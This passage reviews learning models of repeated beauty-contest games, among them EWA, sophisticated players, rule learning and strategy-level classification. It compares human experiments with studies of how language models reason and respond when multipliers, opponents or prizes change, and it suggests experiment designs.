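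James and Reagle compared parameter values at λ = 1. A higher λ would make players respond more strongly to differences in attraction, which might make the parameters easier to tell apart. Their results show why researchers should check parameter recovery before interpreting an estimate of δ or φ, though they don't show that recovery must fail in a beauty contest.

Stahl came close to such a check by simulating 1,000 data sets from the fitted model and re-estimating the parameters on each. The estimated share of players who began with a preference for zero steps ranged from 27% to 55% in the middle 95% of the simulations. So even if the model is right, 115 people playing four rounds give only a rough idea of their initial depths.

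### Players who adapt and players who anticipate adaptation

Ho and colleagues used a learning model in which players base a forecast F on past target numbers,

F(t) = b₁T(t−1) + b₂T(t−2) + …,

where T is the target and the weights b are estimated from the data. An adaptive player replies to this forecast with a guess of pF. A player who anticipates adaptation expects the others to guess pF, and so guesses p²F. About 70% of their subjects replied to the weighted sum of past targets without anticipating that others would do the same.

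If the last two averages were 40.5 and 27, the last two targets were 27 and 18. With all the weight on the latest target, an adaptive player guesses 12 and an anticipating player guesses 8. With 70% of the weight on the latest target and 30% on the one before, they guess 13.8 and 9.2. This model would therefore classify someone who guesses 12 as adaptive, although 12 is two steps from the last average.

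Adaptive players and players who anticipate adaptation react to the same results, and their guesses differ only by a factor of p, so it is hard to tell from one player's guesses which type they are. At p = 2/3, a player who anticipates adaptation makes the same guesses as an adaptive player whose weights are all a third smaller. The model is easier to estimate if all players share the same weights, because the types then form two clusters. Using games with different multipliers also helps, because an extra step lowers a guess by 30% at p = 0.7 and by 10% at p = 0.9, while smaller weights would lower it by the same percentage in both games.

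A language model with fixed weights could play as either type throughout a game, since the prompt supplies the new targets. But eleven copies of one model probably wouldn't split into lasting groups of 70% and 30%. If different copies anticipate adaptation in different rounds, an estimated 30% share would describe how often the model anticipates adaptation rather than how many copies are sophisticated.

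Camerer and colleagues' sophisticated EWA makes a similar distinction. Some players follow the usual EWA rule, and others forecast what those players will learn and reply to the forecast. A sophisticated player must also consider how many others are sophisticated. Suppose the player believes that a share s of the others are, and expects the rest to average A. Ignoring random errors and the player's own effect on the average, the guess x solves

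x = p[(1 − s)A + sx], so x = p(1 − s)A / (1 − ps).

If the last average was 27 and p = 2/3, the adaptive players might average 18 in the next round. A sophisticated player who thinks nobody else is sophisticated then guesses 12. The guess falls to 9 if the player thinks half of the others are sophisticated, and to 0 if the player thinks all of them are. Counted in steps from the last average, the guess goes from 2 to 2.7 to infinity, although the player reasons the same way each time and only the belief about the others changes.

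Studies of people also suggest that measured depth depends on beliefs about opponents. *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2016) estimated a level-k learning model in a repeated beauty contest. People with higher cognitive ability reasoned at a higher level on average when their opponents also had higher ability, so their level can't be a fixed limit on how far they can reason.

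Training could set a language model's ability to forecast other players' learning, while the prompt affects its belief about who those players are. That would fit Kim's finding that GPT-5 guessed much lower against AI models than against humans. If sophisticated copies of one model play a repeated game and each initially thinks the others are adaptive, they will all guess 12 and the target will be 8. That result gives each copy a reason to revise its belief, which would look like an increase in depth even though the model's weights haven't changed.

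### Players who switch rules

In Stahl's theory of rule learning, depth itself can change. Each of the four rules, from zero steps to three, has a score, updated after each round as

new score = β₀ × old score + β₁ × performance.

Performance measures how likely the rule was to produce the winning number, allowing for errors. The model turns these scores into probabilities as EWA does with attractions. Players therefore compare four rules instead of 101 numbers, and experience with a rule remains useful when the winning number changes.

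Stahl estimated β₀ at 0.60 and β₁ at 0.17, so players discounted their initial preferences quite heavily. These are the estimated probabilities for a player in Nagel's fourth session who initially preferred zero steps.

| Round | Zero steps | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 60% | 13% | 20% | 7% |
| 3 | 28% | 14% | 51% | 7% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% | 71% | 5% |

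The player doesn't simply move to the deepest rule available. In Stahl's simulations, players who initially preferred two steps won an average of 0.37 prizes over four rounds. Those who initially preferred three steps won 0.21, slightly fewer than those who preferred one.

On Nagel's data, rule learning had a log-likelihood of 302, compared with 263 for the same rules without systematic switching (higher is better). Stahl also tested a model in which players extend the trend in the averages, which is one explanation for the guess of 12. It scored only 190, but it assumed that everyone except the random players used the same forecasting rule, while the rule-learning model allowed several initial depths. Part of the gap therefore reflects differences between players, and a mixture of different trend followers might fit much better.

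*Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games* tested an improved version of the theory in two runs of 15 rounds, using games with five options per player. It found significant support for rule learning and for differences between individuals, and strongly rejected the idea that everyone responds to what the others did in the previous round. By contrast, Marian, Coman and Bartha's *Learning to Play the Guessing Game* programmed players to follow Nagel's model and Stahl's, and found that neither matched experimental data well. A refined version of Stahl's model came closer.

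Language models could in principle switch rules without any change to their weights, but the prompt would need to show past results so that the model could work out that two steps would have beaten one. If a model switches this way, its depth should return to the initial level when the researcher deletes those results, and fall when the researcher edits them to show that one step would have won. Teo's claim that training fixes a model's level is therefore a prediction about how models use their prompts, and doesn't follow from the weights being fixed.

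In a group of identical copies, the rule that works best could keep changing. If every copy takes one step from the previous average, the target is two steps below that average, so taking two steps would have worked best. Once they all take two, taking three would have worked best. This change is slower in human groups because some players keep taking fewer steps.

### Levels of whole strategies

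Gill and Rosokha define depth by a player's strategy for an entire repeated game instead of by each choice. They studied the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does. Everyone at level 1 or above therefore defects in the one-round game, so we cannot tell how far they reason by analysing the rounds separately.

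In the experiment, 394 students each played 25 repeated games against changing partners. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Before each game, students chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also reported how common they thought each strategy was.

A level-0 player chooses among the ten strategies at random, and each higher level best-responds to the level below. Gill and Rosokha used the reported beliefs to separate levels that led to the same choice. For example, when cooperation paid little, always defecting was a good reply both to random strategies and to opponents who always defect. One student who chose it believed that everyone else would too, and so counted as level 2. These beliefs are more informative than a predicted average in a beauty contest, because they cover ten strategies.

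Few students matched either level exactly, so Gill and Rosokha allowed some error in both beliefs and choices. They measured error as a share of the possible payoff and chose the limit at which the most students fit exactly one of the two levels. The limit was about 11% in the first game and 12% in the last.

| Classification | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
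| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Consistent with both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Consistent with neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among students who fit only one level, the probability of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game. The increase remained when Gill and Rosokha used stricter or looser limits on error, and when they assigned every student to one of the levels.

But learning could produce this clear shift toward level-2 beliefs and choices without deeper reasoning. By the last game, students had seen 24 earlier games. A student who had met many defectors would expect more defection, and those beliefs could resemble a level-2 player's even if the student had never thought about how others reason. The model still defines level 0 as random choice among the ten strategies, which is similar to counting steps from 50 after players have seen the averages. Gill and Rosokha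 did not study how each student responded to their own experience, so their results can't show whether learning or deeper reasoning caused the shift.

In a beauty contest with p = 2/3, "guess four ninths of the last average" could be a strategy for the whole game. It produces a guess of 12 after an average of 27 and lower guesses as the average falls, but the strategy never changes. A language model with fixed weights could follow this strategy throughout one game and adopt another in the next if its prompt included the results of the first.

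To measure this, researchers could ask a model before round 1 what strategy it will use and what strategies it expects from the other players. They could then compare its later guesses with its stated strategy.

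## What happens when the target multiplier or the prize changes between rounds?

Changing the rules between rounds can separate explanations of a player's guesses that fit equally well while the rules stay the same. Suppose the multiplier p has been 2/3 and the last average was 12. A player who cuts the group's number by a third every round out of habit guesses 8, and so does a player who multiplies the last average by p. If the organiser changes p to 4/3 before this round, the first player still guesses 8, but the second guesses 16.

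### One announcement, several predictions

The table shows what four kinds of player would guess next after an average of 12.

| How the player chooses | p stays at 2/3 | p changes to 4/3 | p changes to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of cutting the last average by a third | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One step from the last average | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| One step from 50, ignoring earlier rounds | 33.3 | 66.7 | 25 |
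| Equilibrium reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The change to 4/3 is the stronger test because habit and a reply to the last average would move guesses in opposite directions. After a change to 1/2, their predictions differ by only 2, which is less than the usual scatter in guesses. The change to 1/2 still separates a reply to the last average (6) from fresh reasoning (25).

The deepest reasoning doesn't give the best guess just after the multiplier changes to p = 4/3. If the ten other players all guess 16, any whole number from 17 to 30 would win, while 67 and 100 would both lose. A low guess in that round may come from a player who expects the others to adjust slowly.

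A group that takes one step per round from the last average needs eight rounds to reach 100, passing through 16, 21.3, 28.4, 37.9, 50.6, 67.4 and 89.9. With two steps per round, it needs four. A group that ignores its earlier rounds and opens at 66.7 reaches 100 in its third round, even at one step per round.

If p changes from 2/3 to 4/3 when a group is at 0, the group may never leave, because 4/3 of 0 is still 0. With whole numbers, a group at 1 can get stuck too. Most of Kader and Lee's models were close to 0 by round 10, so changing p at that point could make a model that responds to the record of earlier rounds look as if it had ignored the announcement. A researcher should change p earlier, while the average is still well above 0. The reverse change, from 4/3 to 2/3, does not have this problem, because one step of reasoning from an average of 100 gives 66.7.

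Changing p also separates players who take two steps from the last average from those who take one step from the last target, which editing the record cannot do. In this example the last target was 8, so after p changes to 4/3, the first group guesses 21.3 and the second guesses 10.7. A guess of 10.7 is still ambiguous, because a player who expects everyone else to carry on as before and guess 8 would make it too.

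An EWA player can't respond to the announcement unless the researcher adds something to the model. Its attractions all come from rounds at the old multiplier, so its first guess after the change is the same as if the multiplier had stayed put. With the settings from the earlier worked example and ten rounds at the old multiplier, the old attractions make up 79% of the new ones after one round at the new multiplier, and 49% after three. If the player instead recalculates what each number would have earned in past rounds at the new p, its guesses move up immediately. Anyone who fits EWA to guesses from before and after a change has to choose between these versions.

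### People who moved to a new game

Ho and colleagues changed the multiplier and the range halfway through an experiment with 277 people in 55 groups, 27 with three players and 28 with seven. Each group played ten rounds of one game and then ten of another. In one game, players chose numbers from 0 to 100 and the multiplier was 0.7 or 0.9. In the other, they chose from 100 to 200 and the multiplier was 1.3 or 1.1, so guesses moved up toward 200. Some groups started with the lower range and others with the higher one.

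The new range meant that players could not simply respond to earlier guesses. A group that had settled near 200 and took one step at p = 0.7 would arrive at 140, above the new maximum. A group coming from the lower range would land below the new minimum of 100. Everyone had to find a new starting point, and a habit of raising or lowering guesses would have moved their guesses in the wrong direction.

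In the first round of the second game, the experienced players guessed no differently from people who had never played, but the experienced players' guesses then converged faster. Ten rounds of movement toward equilibrium had not made their first guess in a new game any deeper, even though many had finished the first game with numbers that looked like deep reasoning. They may have converged faster because they expected the other players to respond to the results, or because they were more familiar with the procedure.

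Grosskopf and Nagel kept p at 2/3 and changed the number of players. After the ten rounds in pairs, their students played four rounds in a group of 10 to 18. Another 36 students played the larger game first. The change matters because a player who chooses 0 can't lose in a pair but usually loses in a larger group.

Students who had seen their opponents' numbers chose significantly higher ones when they moved from a pair to the larger group, and students who moved from the larger group to a pair also raised their numbers. Good reasoning could explain only the first increase, because a player who understands the two-player game should raise a guess of 0 when joining a group that may not choose 0, whereas the lower number always wins in a pair. Grosskopf and Nagel therefore describe the increase as a general restart effect.

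Some students did change their choices as they would if they understood the difference between the games. Eight of 34 went from 0 to a positive number when they moved to the larger group, and six of 36 went from a positive number to 0 when they moved to a pair. Students who had received no feedback in the two-player game did not change their choices significantly, as if they saw the two games as the same.

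The restart was only partial, since after either switch students chose lower numbers than inexperienced players of the same game. Students who moved from the larger game to the two-player game also learned it faster. Their median choice was 0 from the fifth round on, compared with the eighth for students who started in pairs. Playing in pairs first did not help students learn the larger game. Guesses in that game normally fall over four rounds, but theirs did not fall significantly. Grosskopf and Nagel suggest that these students felt they had started too low and were still adjusting upward.

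If guesses rise from 12 to 20 when the multiplier p goes from 2/3 to 4/3, players may be using the new multiplier or reacting to the announcement of a new game. To separate the two, experimenters should tell some groups that a new game is starting but leave p unchanged. Lowering p avoids part of the problem, because a restart raises guesses, while applying the lower p to the last average reduces them.

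### When the opponents change

The best guess can also change when new players join, even if the rules stay the same. *Competing Against Experienced and Inexperienced Players* (Slonim, 2005) studied this in two experiments with games similar to Nagel's. Players with no experience behaved the same whether or not their opponents had experience. They quickly learned to take their opponents' experience into account, and after that, play stopped moving toward equilibrium whenever new players entered. Experienced players earned more than less experienced players.

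Stopping can be sensible, as a small example shows. Suppose p is 2/3, half the players are newcomers who average 36, and the veterans all want to hit the target. If the veterans guess 18, the overall average is 27 and the target is 18. Veterans whose last group averaged 6 should therefore guess three times that average. They would have correctly predicted what newcomers do, but they would seem to have gone backward if we counted steps from their last average, and to have become shallower if we counted from 50.

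In separate games, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o different things about its opponents. When told that the others were smart and certain to choose 0, GPT-4o chose 0 from the first round. When told only that they were smart, it started above 0 and reached 0 within a few rounds. When told that they were stupid and would choose random numbers, it seemed to choose randomly too, although the best guess was about 33. GPT-4o may have been imitating the players described in the prompt, as models may also do when a prompt gives them the same abilities as their opponents. No new players joined during a game, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that had seen low averages would guess higher after newcomers joined.

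### Sixteen games in one conversation

Lu, Zhang and colleagues, Natarajkumar and colleagues, Kader and Lee, and Huang and colleagues all kept the multiplier p fixed in their repeated beauty contests with language models. Their results therefore don't show what a model does when p changes partway through a game.

Kader and Lee come closest to testing this, but with a different task, a set of 16 two-player guessing games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed for people. Each player has a multiplier of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5 and tries to guess that multiple of the opponent's number. Each player's guesses also have their own limits, between 100 and 900, and both players know all the limits and multipliers. A guess that misses by 50 still earns 245 of a possible 300 points.

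A model plays all 16 games in one conversation, so its earlier answers remain in context. Its multiplier changes in 11 of the 15 transitions, and ten of those changes cross from below 1 to above 1 or back. In the sixth game, for example, the model's multiplier is 0.5 and the opponent chooses from 100 to 500, so a level-1 player expects 300 and guesses 150. In the seventh, the multiplier is 1.3 and the opponent chooses from 300 to 900, so the same player expects 600 and guesses 780. A model that based each guess on its previous answer would be far off.

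The model faces a new opponent in every game and receives no results, so it has no earlier average on which to base its guess. This rules out one of the explanations that changing the multiplier is meant to separate. The games can test whether a model works out each new problem or carries something over from its previous answers, but not whether it relies on past results instead of reasoning afresh.

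GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash failed nearly all the questions about best replies in this game, so Kader and Lee tested only the other four models, running each through the full set 100 times. For each model, the table gives the estimated τ with its 95% confidence interval and the number of games in which the model gave equilibrium answers more often than the 88 people in the original experiment did.

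| Player | Estimated τ | Games with more equilibrium answers than people gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 2.84 (1.78–4.08) | 12 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 1.94 (1.29–2.91) | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.51 (0.68–2.51) | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 (0.00–1.43) | 3 |
| People | 1.78 (0.81–3.00) | – |

These estimates would be hard to explain if o1 had repeated earlier answers or kept moving in one direction, so it must have recalculated in many of the games. Its multiplier was above 1 in half of the games, yet its estimated depth was much higher than in the one-shot beauty contest at p = 4/3, where its τ was below 1. This fits Kader and Lee's suggestion that familiar text about the beauty contest draws models toward lower numbers, since they think this guessing game is much rarer in training text. The comparison is loose, however, because the opponent's multiplier can keep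 the equilibrium low even when the player's own multiplier is above 1.

o1 gave equilibrium answers more often than people did in each of the first 11 games, but in only one of the last five. This may be because a long conversation makes its reasoning worse. The choice of games could also explain it, since three of the four late games in which o1 had no lead can be solved in one or two steps, and people may have done well at them. Kader and Lee presented the games in a single order and did not start a new conversation for each one, so their results can't separate these explanations.

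### Different multipliers in separate games

Huang and colleagues varied p from 0 to 2 in γ-Bench, but they started a new 20-round game for each value. When p is above 1, the score is the average guess instead of 100 minus the average. At p = 1, any number is an equilibrium if all the players choose it, but the benchmark gives full marks only for an average of 50.

Llama 3.1 70B's guesses moved in the right direction, averaging 17.8 over the 20 rounds at p = 2/3 and 90.9 at p = 2. The size of the adjustment is less convincing, because its average at p = 5/6 was 18.6, almost the same as at p = 2/3, even though each step lowers a guess by only a sixth at p = 5/6, compared with a third at p = 2/3. If its copies opened at 50 and moved at a steady pace, an average of 17.8 means about 0.35 steps per round. The same pace at p = 5/6 would have given an average of about 29.

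GPT-3.5 had shown a similar pattern, with identical averages at p = 1/2 and p = 2/3. Both models may use the multiplier to decide whether to raise or lower their guesses, then adjust them at a pace that depends little on the multiplier's size. Different opening guesses could also explain the averages.

Separate games of this kind show whether a model uses the multiplier it is given, but not whether it would notice a change partway through a game, because each game starts with no history and all its results follow the current rules. When the multiplier changes mid-game, the model has a history of falling averages that conflicts with the latest instruction.

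### How to change p within a model's record

In Kader and Lee's prompts, the multiplier and the worked examples in the first message stay in the prompt for the whole game. If a researcher announces a new multiplier in round 5, the conflicting text may have confused a model that sticks to the old rule and examples. Rewriting the first message creates another conflict, because the targets recorded for earlier rounds would no longer match the stated multiplier. It seems safer to announce that the old rule applied to rounds 1 to 4 and the new one applies from round 5.

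A researcher can also copy one record and extend it in different ways. They could keep the game going at p = 2/3 in one set of copies, tell the model in a second set that a new game is starting at p = 2/3, and tell it in a third that p is now 4/3. The difference between the first two sets would measure the restart effect, and the difference between the last two would measure the response to the multiplier.

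In a fourth set, the model should play at p = 4/3 with no record, to give its opening guess. The fresh guess of 66.7 assumes a level-1 player, but five of Kader and Lee's six models opened their repeated games at level 0 when p was 4/3. For those models, ignoring the record would mean guessing around 50. Comparing the third set with the model's opening guess would show how much the old averages still influence the model.

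The rounds after the change can also show whether a model learns from results. Suppose two models both guess 8 in the first round at p = 4/3, which would show that they followed habit and did not use the announcement. One might start raising its guesses as soon as it sees a target above its guess, while the other keeps lowering them for several more rounds.

### Larger prizes and different best choices

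Changing the size of a fixed prize should not affect a player's best guess, because the expected payoff is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning, and the guess most likely to win is the best one at any prize. A larger prize may make people think harder, and EWA predicts that choices become less random if λ stays the same. With λ = 3, raising the prize from 1 to 2 makes a number whose attraction equals the full prize about 400 times as likely to be chosen as a number with zero attraction, up from 20 times.

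Changing what the prize depends on can change the best guess, even among guesses that would all win. Suppose ten players guess 12 at p = 2/3. With a fixed prize, an eleventh player can win with any whole number from 3 to 11, and all are equally good. If the winner instead receives their own number in euros, 11 is the best choice. A player who keeps guessing 5 after this change overlooks a better choice, which isn't true if the fixed prize merely doubles.

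Grosskopf and Nagel changed the prize along with the group size. The winner of a round received 100 pesetas in a pair and 1,000 in the larger group, or 1 and 10 euros in later sessions. Choices rose when students moved to the larger prize and also when they moved to the smaller one, so the size of the prize can't explain both increases. The larger prize was also worth only slightly more to the average player, because 16 or 18 people were competing for it.

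Kader and Lee deliberately left money out of their prompts. A language model can't spend a prize, so a larger one could affect its choices only through how it processes the text describing the prize.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested the effect of payoff scale in a prisoner's dilemma instead of a beauty contest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large each played ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. They introduce the numbers as payoffs but report the results as penalties, and only penalties fit their description of option A as defection. Option A carries a penalty of 0 or 6 points, depending on the opponent's choice, and option B carries a penalty of 2 or 10. A is always better for the individual, although both players lose less if both choose B. Both facts remain true when every penalty is multiplied by 0.1 or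 10.

The models' choices changed nonetheless. GPT-4o defected more when the numbers were small, Mistral Large defected more when they were large, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. In the Vietnamese games with the smallest numbers, Claude seemed to misread the scale and try to increase its penalties. Some of the apparent response to the stakes may therefore be a misunderstanding of decimals or units. Each game also kept one scale throughout, so the models never saw the stakes change.

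A second experiment by Huynh and colleagues changed the incentives more substantially. In a public goods game, three players each decided whether to put 10 points into a pot, which the program multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared equally. A player who contributed got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 points from their own 10. The loss from contributing became much smaller as the multiplier rose, but keeping the points was always the best choice. The models nevertheless contributed more at higher multipliers in most conditions.

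γ-Bench contains a similar comparison with ten players, where keeping everything is again the best choice at every multiplier that Huang and colleagues used. Llama 3.1 70B contributed about 5% of its tokens when the pot returned nothing and 17% when it quadrupled. GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts whatever the multiplier, even when it could get nothing back. Neither model's choices can be best replies for a player who cares only about its own payoff, but only Llama's responded to the size of the return.

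If incentives affect guesses in the same way in a beauty contest, a model might change its number after a larger prize is announced, even though its best guess is the same. To test this, an experimenter could double a fixed prize in round 5 for one set of copies, which gives them no reason to change how they guess. For another set, the experimenter could announce that the winner will now receive a prize equal to the number they chose, which gives each copy a reason to choose the highest number that it still expects to win.
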